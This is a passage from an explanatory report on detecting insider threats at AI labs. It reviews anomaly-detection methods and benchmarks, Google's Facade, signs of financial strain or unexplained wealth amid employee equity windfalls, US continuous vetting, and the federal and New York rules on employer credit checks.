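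The alarm can't detect when some people stop working. A researcher who averages three changes a week with a standard deviation of 3 would reach a z-score of only −1 by stopping completely. The formula also fails when an employee opens a restricted project for the first time, which is the observation that matters most to security. Their previous visits have a mean and standard deviation of zero, so the calculation divides by zero. Software for detecting unusual behaviour has to handle such cases in another way.

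### How the software works

Behaviour-analysis software turns logs into features, which are numbers that describe what somebody did. Many programs summarise one person's activity on one day, which researchers call a user-day. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) used features such as after-hours activity, files copied, emails to outside addresses, and how much the person differed from others in the same role.

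The program then builds a model of normal activity. It seldom has many real attacks to learn from, so a common approach is to train it on ordinary behaviour and treat activity that fits the model poorly as unusual. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, removed all the known anomalies from their training data. A lab could not remove every anomaly with confidence, because the activity of an employee who was already stealing files would be in its record of normal behaviour.

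Isolation forest is a widely used algorithm that takes a different route. It relies on the fact that an unusual point is easy to separate from the rest:

1. Draw a random sample of user-days, typically 256.
2. Choose one feature at random, such as files copied, and a random cut-off between its lowest and highest values in the sample. Divide the user-days into those above and those below.
3. Repeat this within each group until every user-day is alone. The series of splits forms a tree. In practice the program stops early and estimates the remaining splits.
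4. Build about a hundred trees from fresh samples, and work out the average number of splits, h, that it takes to isolate a given user-day.
5. Convert the average into an anomaly score, s = 2^(−h/c), where c is the average number of splits to expect for a sample of that size. For 256 user-days, c is about 10.2.

If one employee copied 900 files on a day when everyone else copied between 0 and 40, a random cut-off between 0 and 900 would have a 96 percent chance of falling between 40 and 900 and isolating that employee at once. If that employee's day takes four splits to isolate, on average across all the trees, its score is about 0.76, compared with 0.5 for a typical day that takes 10.2 splits.

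The program puts the highest scores into a review queue, and analysts work down it until they run out of time. The score measures only how unusual a day was, so the analyst still has to find out whether the employee was stealing 900 files or moving them to a new server.

### Results on artificial data

Researchers usually test these programs on the CERT insider threat dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University generated artificially. They rely on it because real data with known culprits is hard to obtain, according to *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026). Baweja, Barr and Murphy found in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026) that even nuclear facilities have little such data. One popular release, r4.2, covers 1,000 imaginary employees from January 2010 to mid-2011. It contains almost 33 million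 activities, including 7,316 that experts planted as the abnormal behaviour of 70 employees, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025).

Kausar and colleagues ran isolation forest on a subset of r4.2 with 252 users. It flagged 90 percent of the malicious users, and 46 percent of the users it flagged were malicious. It also raised about 15 false alarms a day, although the subset has records for only about 150 people on an average day.

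Even these results overstate how well the method works. The detection rates that Kausar and colleagues report are consistent with a subset that kept all 70 malicious users. If they used that subset, 28 percent of the people in it were insiders, a share no employer has, and picking names at random would have had a predictive value of 28 percent. Kausar and colleagues also wrongly describe CERT as real enterprise data.

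Other papers report much better scores. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested four detection methods on CERT and obtained F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.96. F1 combines the detection rate and the predictive value into one number, where 1 is perfect. They then built a richer dataset in which language models played the staff of a technology company, a finance firm and a medical institution, each with 20 people. The same four methods scored between 0.69 and 0.82 on this data. The abstract gives averages of 0.99 and 0.83, which do not match the detailed results, but both sets of figures show a clear drop.

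Yu and colleagues also asked five security experts to rate samples of the logs for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. CERT, whose emails consist largely of meaningless combinations of words, averaged 1.78, and the new dataset scored 4.20. Detectors trained on CERT typically flagged all the normal activity in the new data as malicious. But the new data is artificial too, in that attacks make up about a fifth of its log entries.

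Language models can also be used to detect insider threats. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten models on 51 days of logs from a simulated company, where 96.4 percent of the records were harmless. Some models were equally accurate in their final verdicts but differed about a hundredfold in how often they flagged innocent activity at the first stage. A lab that chose between them only on the accuracy of their verdicts could get a large number of false alerts. The simulation had only three culprits, so its results are weak evidence of how often such models would catch a real one.

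Flynt's simulation includes chat messages, which CERT lacks. The disgruntled employee writes passive-aggressive messages, while the malicious one deliberately keeps a neutral tone. This difference is Flynt's design choice, not a finding, but it is sensible because a careful thief would avoid sounding angry.

The CERT dataset records logins, files, emails, websites and devices such as USB drives, but not code reviews, tickets or missed deadlines. Its benchmark results therefore don't show that software can spot a compromised employee from declining work. They are evidence only about monitoring how people use systems, and fairly weak evidence even for that.

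### A test on real company activity

Google has used a program called Facade to look for insider threats since 2018. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested it on real activity at the company, and they published the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. This is much better evidence than any result on CERT, because the program had to find its targets among the ordinary work of more than 100,000 employees.

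Facade asks whether a particular person would be expected to open a particular file. It describes the person by the colleagues they meet, review code with and share a manager with, and it describes the file by who has opened it before. During training, it learns to tell real pairs of people and files from pairs that the program has mixed up at random. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this ranks events by a ratio that statisticians call lift:

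lift = P(action given the person's context) / P(action)

Suppose that one in 100,000 file accesses at the company involves a certain design document, but among people who work with its authors the figure is one in 1,000. For them the lift is 100, so the access is unremarkable. For an employee with no links to the team, the figure might be one in 10 million. The lift is then 0.01, and the access moves towards the top of the list. Ranking by lift avoids flagging people merely because they work on something obscure.

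Facade also drops an event if several people with similar colleagues open similar files at about the same time. The assumption is that they share a business reason and that an attacker would struggle to compromise them all. For requests to internal websites and services, this step cut the false alarm rate (the share of innocent events flagged) by a factor of more than 20 at the strictest settings.

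For the test, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some targeted AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Kantchelian and colleagues calculated that analysts who examined the ten highest-ranked people each day would have found three or four of the 15. They assumed, generously, that the analysts would recognise every attacker they examined.

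For a company of that size, catching a fifth or a quarter of the attackers with ten checks a day is impressive. But most of them still got through, and nearly all the people analysts examined were innocent. The volunteers had instructions to go outside their usual area, which is the behaviour Facade looks for. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade can't detect a rogue employee who takes sensitive files relevant to their own work, and that Google relies on other defences for such cases. A researcher at an AI lab who steals the model they are building would be one of these cases.

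The researchers also tested what happens when past thefts contaminate the training data. While auditing one event in 100,000, Facade could still find attacks after the researchers planted up to four copies of the simulated attacks in its record of normal behaviour. With 256 copies, it did worse than chance. So a few old thefts would do little damage to detection, but a long-running theft could become part of what the program treats as normal.

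A model trained a year before the test did about as well as a fresh one. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse experience across the field, where each person's normal behaviour drifts, analysts have to keep adjusting the models, and a model from one company seldom works at another. Facade probably avoids some of the drift because it updates its information about each person's colleagues every day. Ciocarlie and colleagues hope that AI agents able to read the context of an event will reduce false alarms, but their position paper does not test the idea.

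### What is different in an AI lab

Several standard detection features are much less useful in a lab. Flynt's simulation treats some logins between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. as signs of a malicious insider, but a researcher whose training run fails at midnight will log in then, and so will the colleagues who help. A detection program can allow for this by comparing people with others on the same run. A fixed rule about office hours would mostly flag the people who maintain the computers.

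The size of a transfer is just as unreliable a signal. Flynt's simulated thief gathers between 50 and 800 megabytes over several days. Labs save copies of a model during training and move them between storage systems, so a routine transfer can be thousands of times larger than that theft. The most valuable code may fit in a few megabytes. It makes more sense to watch where data goes, and to use the kind of cap RAND describes, than to look for days when someone moves an unusually large amount of data.

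AI systems that write code pose a more basic problem for measuring output. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported, and other labs may differ, but a baseline that spanned those months would mostly reflect the arrival of a new tool.

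If AI agents write ten of the engineer's 12 weekly code changes, a fall to five could mean that the agents were unavailable or that she gave them a harder task. Missing a real change in her work is a more serious error. She could lose all interest in her job, or spend half the week working for somebody else, and the agents might keep her total at 12. Reviewers' complaints about quality would partly be about the model's work. Her own contribution is deciding what to build and noticing when the agents are wrong, and nobody has a good weekly measure of that.

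AI agents also make access records harder to interpret. An agent working under an engineer's account can open hundreds of files in a few minutes, and the log may show only the engineer's name. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade does not apply to AI agents, because it describes people through their colleagues and an agent has none. A lab needs separate identities for its agents, and a record of who assigned each task, before it can tell whether an employee asked for an unusual access or the agent made it unprompted.

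The instructions may be the most informative part of that record. The allegation about Abdulrahman Alfozan's Codex searches rests on what he asked for, which a count of opened files would not have shown. But reading these instructions is far more intrusive than counting files, because employees may also type half-formed ideas and private worries into the same tool.

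## Noticing a change in someone's finances

A lab has its employees' access records, but their financial records are mostly with banks, brokers and families. It usually learns about an employee's finances by chance, from a payroll form or a remark at lunch. These clues may suggest money trouble or unexpected wealth, which call for different responses.

Financial strain is difficulty in meeting one's obligations (material strain) or distress about money (psychological strain). Someone under strain may be more open to a bribe, so strain matters most before anything has happened. An employer who notices it can offer a loan or debt advice, which may remove the person's reason to take a bribe. Unexplained affluence could mean that the person has already taken one, and the employer then needs to find out where the money came from.

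Someone who takes a bribe may also show no sign of new wealth. Suppose an engineer owes $60,000, sells some of his employer's code for that amount and pays off the debt. He still drives the same car. A programme that checked only for debt would rate him a lower risk just after the sale.

### What an employer sees without a credit check

The strongest evidence of debt an employer receives is a wage garnishment, an order to withhold part of someone's pay and send it to a creditor. Payroll staff have to see the order to carry it out, but that doesn't mean the security team should see it. Garnishment is also a late sign, because an ordinary lender usually has to win a court case first. Many orders to withhold pay are for child support, and a parent can have one without having missed a payment.

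Other signs are weaker, and they reach different parts of the company.

| What comes up | Who sees it | What it may suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage garnishment | Payroll | Strain | It arrives late, and may be routine child support |
| Request for a pay advance or a loan from a retirement plan | Payroll or benefits staff | Strain | People also borrow for a house deposit or a medical bill |
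| Inflated expense claims | Finance staff and the manager | Strain, or plain dishonesty | Honest mistakes are common |
| Sale of shares through the company | Staff who manage equity | A lawful source of wealth | It says nothing about other income |
| Declared outside work or gifts | The manager or compliance staff | Income from an outside party | A compromised employee can leave things out |
| Remarks and visible spending | Colleagues | Strain or affluence | People exaggerate, borrow, and have rich relatives |

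False expense claims, undeclared gifts and undeclared second jobs are misconduct whatever the reason for them, so an employer can deal with them without asking about the employee's debts.

An employer can't see bank balances, foreign accounts or accounts in a relative's name. Ahmad Abouammo's $100,000 went to a relative's account, according to the indictment. The employer can't detect most cryptocurrency payments either. Many cryptocurrencies publicly record every transfer, but they identify the parties by strings of characters, and the employer doesn't know whose they are. A credit report, where the law allows one, would show some debts but none of these accounts or payments.

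An employer mostly notices debts that have gone to court and wealth that someone shows off, so it would likely miss a bribe that a careful employee leaves untouched in a cousin's account abroad.

### Measuring worry about money

Many insider risk programmes use the size of a person's debts to judge risk. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has argued that these programmes should pay more attention to how people feel about their finances. It noted that some insiders became spies to clear debts of about $1,000, while many people who owe $100,000 never harm their employer.

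MITRE's *Defining and Measuring Psychological Financial Strain (not Debt)*, a 2024 summary of its research, proposes that people who are both in financial difficulty and distressed about money pose the highest risk. It ranks people who are distressed but not in difficulty second, people who are in difficulty but not distressed third, and people who are neither last.

The ranking is plausible, but MITRE gave no rates of betrayal for the four groups. Its examples are good evidence that the amount of debt is a poor predictor of betrayal, but not that worry is a better one, because MITRE did not count the many people who worry about money and stay loyal.

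Its researchers then tried to find out whether anyone could measure this kind of distress. They reviewed more than 700 papers in psychology and economics and, according to MITRE's *Identifying and Validating Observable Measures of Psychological Financial Strain (not Debt)*, consulted 27 practitioners who vet staff or work on insider threats. From a list of 111 candidates they chose eight characteristics to test:

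1. feeling that it is difficult to meet one's needs and obligations
2. feeling that one often fails to meet them
3. worry and stress about money
4. expecting to be unable to meet future needs
5. self-esteem that depends on money
6. putting money first
7. unwillingness to change one's lifestyle, for example by ordering food less often
8. unwillingness to deal with debt, for example by consolidating loans

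The test involved 323 employees of a medium-sized organisation in Washington, D.C., where staff commonly undergo vetting for employment or a security clearance. Each employee answered a 92-item questionnaire about themselves and chose a family member, a close friend and a manager, who answered the same items about them. The employees also let the researchers look at their web browsing on the corporate network.

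Family members could assess three of the eight characteristics, managers could assess one, and close friends could assess none. Combining the scores of family members and managers made one more characteristic measurable, for a total of five. MITRE also found that it could cut the employees' own questionnaire from 92 items to 29.

None of the characteristics had a statistically significant relationship with visits to finance-related websites. If the researchers had browsing records for all 323 people, they had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.16, so any link is probably weak. Perhaps people check their bank accounts on their own phones. MITRE concluded that there was no evidence to justify proactively using browsing activity to look for financial strain. This result is useful to labs whose software vendors offer that kind of monitoring.

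The results for family members are hard for a lab to use. A husband in a research study has little reason to hide his wife's money worries, but he would have good reason to if he knew his answers would go to her employer's security team. The questions would also alarm him. A lab can easily ask its managers, but they could judge only one of the eight characteristics. MITRE also recommended interviewing close friends where possible, which is odd because friends could assess none of the eight.

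MITRE validated a measure of strain by comparing employees' answers with those of people who knew them. It had no comparison group of known insiders, so it did not test whether strain predicts betrayal. MITRE recommended trying the measures in real insider risk programmes and has since listed financial strain among the topics for which it is seeking funding.

A lab can act on the sensible part of this work without a validated questionnaire. It can offer confidential financial advice to all staff without first working out who is worried.

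### Calculating unexplained funds

Affluence is easier to define in numbers than worry is. Forensic accountants compare what a person paid out over a period with what the person lawfully received:

unexplained funds = spending + growth in assets + debt repaid − known lawful income

Suppose an engineer takes home $230,000 in a year and receives another $400,000, after tax, from selling company shares. Her known income is $630,000. In the same year she spends $150,000 on living costs, puts $600,000 into a house and repays $150,000 of old loans. These total $900,000, so $270,000 is unexplained.

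An inheritance could account for all of it, and so could her husband's salary, if he earned $270,000 after tax and they paid for the house together. In that case, an investigator who knew only her income would probably find a gap every year.

An accountant doing this calculation should value assets at what the engineer paid for them, because otherwise a $2 million rise in the price of her unsold shares would look like $2 million of unexplained income. If she took $270,000 of the money for the house from an old savings account, her assets grew by only $330,000, and nothing is unexplained. But an investigator who didn't know about the account would still see the gap.

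New borrowing counts as a lawful source of funds, although it isn't income. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* notes that employees at AI companies may be able to borrow against their shares to buy property. An engineer who did this could buy a house without selling any shares, so the company's record of share sales would not show where the money came from.

The method also misses money that the investigator cannot trace. If someone pays the engineer $500,000 in cryptocurrency and she leaves it alone, it adds nothing to her known spending or assets, so a result of zero doesn't rule out such a payment.

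An employer usually knows only the first two figures in the example, the engineer's pay and the proceeds of any share sale it ran. The others are in bank statements, loan papers and her husband's tax return, so the calculation belongs in a formal inquiry, where she consents to hand over documents or a court orders their release. A lab that tried to do the calculation for every employee, by guessing at living costs and looking up house prices, would mostly flag people with rich parents.

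Even a well-documented gap between someone's income and spending is only a reason to ask more questions. This was true of Aldrich Ames until investigators matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

### Why sudden wealth is ordinary in AI labs

The $400,000 share sale in the example would be a small one at a leading lab. OpenAI let staff sell $1.5 billion of shares in 2024, a year before the $6.6 billion sale of October 2025. It then bought back about $7 billion from current and former employees in a deal reported in August 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.)

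The amounts employees sold in the October 2025 sale varied widely around the $11 million average. More than 75 people sold the $30 million maximum, according to HODL FM, a site that relayed a Wall Street Journal report, so the others sold about $8 million on average. Fortune (2025) reported that the total fell short of the $10 billion or more that OpenAI had allowed. Two engineers with the same job and number of shares could therefore have very different amounts of cash if one sold and the other waited.

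Anthropic's staff had a still larger windfall in November 2026. The company priced its IPO at $83 a share, and trading began on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). Much of the staff's wealth was in options, which give an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed exercise price. Employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, along with other equity awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At $83 a share, these holdings were worth close to $250 billion. The company had around 5,300 employees.

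Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the money is divided. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million each and about 2,800 held more than $10 million. *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a lower estimate from the research firm Sacra, that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold at least $1 million. The difference is probably due in part to Sacra counting only vested equity, which employees have already earned by staying long enough. Reuters could not verify either estimate. Even if Sacra's lower estimate is right, a new fortune at Anthropic is too common to be a useful warning sign.

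An employee's seniority doesn't show how much money they should have. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised an administrative job managing calendars and handling expense claims, with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and equity as "a major component of the total compensation". Options granted that year had an average exercise price of $1.30, and a hypothetical grant of 20,000 would be worth about $1.6 million before tax at the IPO price. A manager hired just before the IPO might have a much higher salary but far less money. A colleague who knew only their job titles could easily become suspicious if the assistant bought a new house.

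The timing of share sales is more informative. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and up to another 35 percent after the company announces its results for fiscal 2026. A burst of spending soon after either date has an obvious explanation. A burst between those periods is harder to explain, but the employee may have borrowed against their shares or saved the proceeds of an earlier sale.

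Donations can be misleading too. According to Mint, Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares and receive a three-to-one match from the company. A $1 million pledge would bring another $3 million from Anthropic, so someone who saw only the $4 million total could greatly overestimate how much the employee had given.

A lab may also know less about its employees' share dealings after it goes public. When it runs a private sale, it knows who sold and how much they received. Once the shares trade on an exchange, staff may be able to move them to a broker of their choice. OpenAI could face this change soon. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, although some reports suggest the listing may slip to 2027.

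Sudden wealth sometimes comes from a competitor's legitimate job offer. Fortune reported that Meta had offered nine-figure pay packages to researchers at OpenAI and other labs. A researcher who starts looking at very expensive houses may only be about to resign to take an offer like that.

An employee with valuable equity can still be short of cash. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), notes that the longer a company stays private, the more easily staff equity becomes a tax and cash-flow problem. An employee may have to pay to exercise options, and may owe tax on shares that are hard to sell. Some employees also choose not to sell when they can, and could hold millions in equity while needing a pay advance. In a share sale earlier in 2026, Anthropic staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly offered to buy,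 possibly because employees expected a better price after the IPO.

Recent hires may feel strain for another reason. The typical home sold in San Francisco in October 2026 cost $1.7 million, nearly 19 percent more than a year earlier. Someone who joined a lab that year on an excellent salary might work beside people who could buy several such homes. MITRE's list includes self-esteem that depends on money, so this person might score highly on that item without being in debt. Nobody appears to have studied whether this makes anyone at a lab easier to bribe.

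### How the US government watches cleared staff

The US government already monitors the finances of people cleared to see classified information. It has powers that an AI lab lacks. Applicants for clearance sign releases that let the government examine their records, and must accept continued checks to keep their access.

They also have to report changes themselves under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which is strictest for people with the most sensitive access. These people must report bankruptcy, garnishment, debts more than 120 days overdue, and unusual gains of $10,000 or more, such as an inheritance. Reporting a windfall gives an honest person a chance to explain it before anyone becomes suspicious. The $10,000 threshold would be far too low for a lab if it applied to company shares, since an Anthropic employee would pass it by selling 121 shares at the IPO price.

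The government used to investigate clearance holders again every few years. In the early 2020s it largely replaced these reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers check databases for new information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs the main service and describes it in *Continuous Vetting*. The checks cover credit, financial activity, foreign travel, crime, terrorism and public records. When a check produces an alert, staff decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing. If so, investigators and adjudicators, the officials who decide on clearances, gather the facts. The agency may work with the person to resolve the problem, or it may suspend or revoke the clearance.

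The best public breakdown of alerts by type, in ClearanceJobs' *Update on DoD Continuous Evaluation Alert Statistics*, runs only to June 2019. By then the Defense Department had enrolled about 1,347,000 people in an earlier version of the programme and received 81,260 alerts. Of these, 30,858 (38 percent) concerned finances, more than twice the 14,426 about criminal conduct. ClearanceJobs puts the financial share at 55 percent, but that appears to be a share of only the alerts it lists by type.

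In fiscal 2021, the agency received 19,000 alerts about 14,000 contractors, roughly 6 percent of those with clearances, according to ClearanceJobs' *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders*. Most of the alerts were about crime or finances, and 8,000 concerned matters that the contractor should have reported but had not. A duty to report is not enough by itself, even when people could lose their clearance for ignoring it. Some probably hid their problems, and others may not have known that they had to report an overdue debt.

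In the last quarter of 2025, continuous vetting produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts of all kinds for every hundred people enrolled, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a recruitment site for cleared workers. At that rate, a lab with 5,300 employees would have about 60 new alerts to investigate every quarter, even before allowing for its staff's unusual finances.

The government itself has struggled to keep up with alerts. The number of alert cases awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council, which oversees the vetting reforms, also counts how many alerts brought new information and how many repeated something already reported, but it does not publish how many were about money or how many financial alerts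 led to the discovery of a spy.

In 2026, contractors' representatives pressed the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) to say what types of alerts it was generating and how long they took to resolve, ClearanceJobs reported. LaToya Coleman of the defence contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had delayed employees moving to new positions or programmes (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). An alert can therefore delay an employee's move before anyone has decided whether it matters.

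Most of the public information about outcomes concerns clearances. In the U.S. Army's *Continuous vetting*, an official told soldiers that most clearance denials and revocations are over financial issues. Debt is one of the grounds on which adjudicators can refuse a clearance, so the statement reflects how often they use that ground. It does not show that most of those people were likely to become spies.

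The Army also encourages soldiers to report money problems promptly so that their commander can help, and it runs a financial readiness programme to prevent such problems. A lab could adopt this approach without copying the database checks. It could ask staff to declare payments and gifts from outside parties, with the lab's own shares exempt. It could also keep debt advice separate from the security team, because employees are more likely to ask for help with a debt if doing so doesn't open a security file.

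## Credit checks: what they show and when the law allows them

The government reviews credit files when it vets cleared staff, and an AI lab can buy much of the same information. In a credit check, an employer asks a credit reporting company for a report on a person's debts and repayment history. In the United States, the employer needs the person's written permission, and some states forbid the check for most jobs. Researchers who work with trade secrets are usually exempt from these bans, but many of them are so well paid that a credit report is unlikely to show anything worrying.

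### What a credit report contains

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion hold credit files on most American adults. The U.S. Code defines nationwide companies of this kind as those that collect public records and the account information lenders regularly supply. A report for an employer typically lists credit cards, mortgages, car loans and student loans, with the balance on each and any late payments. It also lists bankruptcies and debts in collection. It leaves out the credit score, the number lenders use to summarise a file.

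A credit report doesn't show the person's salary or assets such as bank balances, cash, shares and cryptocurrency, and it usually omits foreign accounts and loans from relatives. The three major credit bureaus also removed civil judgments and tax liens from their files in 2017 and 2018, so a report may not show the court judgment behind a wage garnishment. A researcher who moved to San Francisco from Beijing or London last year may have an almost empty file, even if they have large debts in the country they left.

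Late payments are the best evidence of financial strain in a credit report. Balances are harder to interpret, because lenders usually report the amount on the latest statement. An engineer who charges $15,000 of travel to a card each month and pays it off in full will still appear to owe $15,000.

The only sign of a bribe on a credit report, if any, would be debt that disappears between one report and the next, and many honest employees also clear their debts after selling shares. A credit report would not have shown the house Aldrich Ames bought with cash either. It lists only mortgages, so someone who buys a house with cash looks the same as a renter.

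Credit files also contain mistakes. In a study the Federal Trade Commission published in 2012, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in four found at least one error that might affect their credit score. For about 5 percent of the participants, the corrections raised their score enough that they might have got a cheaper loan.

Federal law normally requires credit reporting companies to leave out bankruptcies after ten years and most other negative information after seven. These limits don't apply to reports for jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which includes nearly every research job at a leading lab.

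### The federal procedure

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 and has amended it several times. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, a lab that wants a credit report on an employee has to take these steps:

1. The lab tells the employee in writing that it may obtain a report for employment purposes. The document must contain only this disclosure, so a paragraph in the employment contract is not enough.
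2. The employee authorises the report in writing, on the same document if the lab prefers.
3. The lab certifies to the credit reporting company that it has done both of these things, that it will follow the rules on adverse action, and that it will not use the report to break equal employment law.
4. Before it takes any adverse action based even partly on the report, the lab gives the employee a copy and a written description of their rights.
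5. After the action, the lab sends a final notice. This names the company that supplied the report, explains that the company did not make the decision, and tells the employee how to get a free copy and dispute errors.

The Act covers reports used for promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring, and the U.S. Code defines adverse action to include any employment decision that adversely affects a current employee. Suppose a lab finds three missed loan payments in an engineer's report and decides to take her off the team that handles model weights. This would probably count as adverse action, since losing the work could harm her career, so the lab would have to give her the report before it moved her. The Act sets no fixed waiting period, but she needs enough time to dispute errors, such as a loan that belongs to someone else with her name.

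This is good protection for an innocent engineer. It also tells a guilty one that the lab is looking at her finances.

Only federal agencies can use the Act's exception for national security investigations, so a lab that fears a foreign spy cannot rely on it. The exception lifts only the duty to give the employee the report before acting on it, and only if the head of the agency or a senior delegate finds in writing that handing it over would endanger someone, harm the investigation or cause one of a few other listed problems. The agency still needs the employee's consent.

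### Whether consent at hiring covers later checks

The Act allows the disclosure "at any time before the report is procured" and doesn't require a new one for each report. FTC staff concluded in 2011 that a single form can cover a person's whole employment if it clearly says so. In *Kelchner v. Sycamore Manor Health Center* (2004), a federal court in Pennsylvania also accepted general authorisations of this kind and ruled against an employee who had refused to sign one.

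A lab can therefore ask new staff to agree to credit checks throughout their employment. Federal law would then let it order a report three years later without notifying them again. The lab should not rely on a form that mentions only the job application for later checks.

The California Legislature's *AB 22* (2011) adds requirements. Before requesting a report, the employer must give the person written notice that names the report's source, identifies which of the state's permitted grounds applies to the person's job, and includes a box to tick for a free copy. If an employee moves from accounts to research, the ground in the old notice may no longer apply, so the safest course is to give a new notice before every check.

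### Why the misconduct exclusion doesn't help

Before 2003, the Fair Credit Reporting Act often required an employer that suspected theft to do something close to asking the suspect for permission to investigate. The FTC explained in testimony on workplace investigations that if the employer hired an outside investigator who interviewed colleagues, the findings were usually an "investigative consumer report", and after amendments in 1996 the employer had to give notice of it.

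In 2003 Congress excluded some of these investigations from the definition of a consumer report. The exclusion covers an outside investigator's findings about suspected misconduct at work, or about compliance with the law or the employer's existing written policies. The investigator may share the findings only with the employer, public authorities and a few others. An employer that disciplines someone based on the findings must give them a summary but can keep some sources confidential.

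The investigator also must not be looking into the person's "credit worthiness, credit standing, or credit capacity", which rules out credit checks. A lab could hire a firm, without telling an engineer first, to find out whether he copied restricted files, but it could not have the firm order his credit report without telling him first.

It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a search for unexplained affluence. An investigator who checks property records to see whether the engineer has bought a second house is looking into his wealth, not whether he repays his debts, so a lab's lawyers might argue that it does. That argument is weaker if the investigator also looks for debts, and the lab would still need the engineer's consent to get a credit report.

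### New York's ban

Some states ban the credit check even when the person consents. New York's governor signed such a ban in December 2025, and it took effect on 18 April 2026. Fuchs lists the ten earlier states in *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers’ Use of Credit*: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Nevada, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. New York City, Chicago, Philadelphia and Washington, D.C. have local laws.

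The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) forbids employers to request or use the credit history of an applicant or employee for employment purposes. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the ban applies throughout a person's employment. It would therefore stop a lab from repeating checks on most staff every six months.

The ban covers more than credit reports, because "consumer credit history" also includes what an employer learns by asking the person about missed payments, debts in collection, credit limits or bankruptcies. A security officer who asks a receptionist whether she is behind on her car loan could break the law without ordering a report. A lab could also break it by copying the government's rule that cleared staff must report overdue debts. A rule that staff must declare gifts and outside jobs is safe, because neither is credit history.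 MITRE's questions about worry are borderline, since some are about whether a person often fails to meet their obligations.

The law also bars credit reporting companies from supplying the forbidden information, unless the job is exempt. Fuchs expects that these companies may challenge this part of the law as conflicting with the federal Act. He also notes that the law could protect a New York resident who applies for a job in another state, so a San Francisco lab that hires remote staff cannot ignore it.

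Two of the eight exemptions matter most to an AI lab. One is for people in "a non-clerical position having regular access to trade secrets", and also covers intelligence and national security information. The other is for jobs with "regular duties that allow the employee to modify digital security systems". How far they reach depends on the job:

- A researcher who trains unreleased models has a good chance of falling under the trade secrets exemption. The information must be valuable because it is secret, the employer must make reasonable efforts to protect it, and it must be "the end product of significant innovation". Model weights meet this description easily. The results of last week's failed experiment are valuable to a competitor too, but it is harder to call them an end product.
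- A security engineer who sets the rules for who can open the weights fits the words of the security exemption, because changing such rules is a regular part of the job.
- An office manager who books travel and meeting rooms fits neither. She may walk past whiteboards covered in research, but that is not regular access to trade secrets in the ordinary sense, and a court might also see her job as clerical. The law does not define "non-clerical", as Mayer Brown (2026) notes.

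New York City has had almost the same law since 2015, and its enforcement agency reads the exemptions much more strictly. The NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Stop Credit Discrimination in Employment Act* (2015) limits the security exemption to executives, such as a chief technology officer who controls access to all of a company's systems. An ordinary security engineer would not qualify and would need the trade secrets exemption instead. The guidance also says that trade secrets don't include "recipes, formulas, customer lists, processes" and other information that junior staff regularly use. AI researchers often call a training method a recipe. The Commission probably meant restaurant recipes, but a lab would have to argue that its training methods can still count as trade secrets.

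The state law leaves stricter local rules in place, so a lab with an office in Manhattan has to follow both state and city rules. Morgan Lewis' *New York State to Prohibit Employers’ Use of Consumer Credit Information* (2026) suggests using the city's guidance to interpret the state law as well, but warns that courts may not follow it.

Under the city's guidance, no exemption covers a whole company or industry. The employer has to prove that the particular job qualifies. It should also keep a record for five years of each exemption it used, why it applied, and how the credit history affected the decision. The city can impose penalties of up to $125,000, or $250,000 for wilful violations, even if the employee suffered no harm.

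State penalties are less certain. Morgan Lewis says employees can sue for actual damages and legal fees but not punitive damages, while FordHarrison's *New York Employers Beware* says punitive damages are available for wilful violations. A lab should assume FordHarrison is right until a court decides.

Some published advice is also out of date. The 2025 law directed the state's Division of Human Rights to ask employers how they used the exemptions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that provision, and BillTrack50's *NY S08789* (2026) dates the governor's signature to 13 February. In April, Mayer Brown was still telling employers to expect such requests. Keeping records is still sensible, because employers may have to defend their use of an exemption in court.

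### California's wider exemptions

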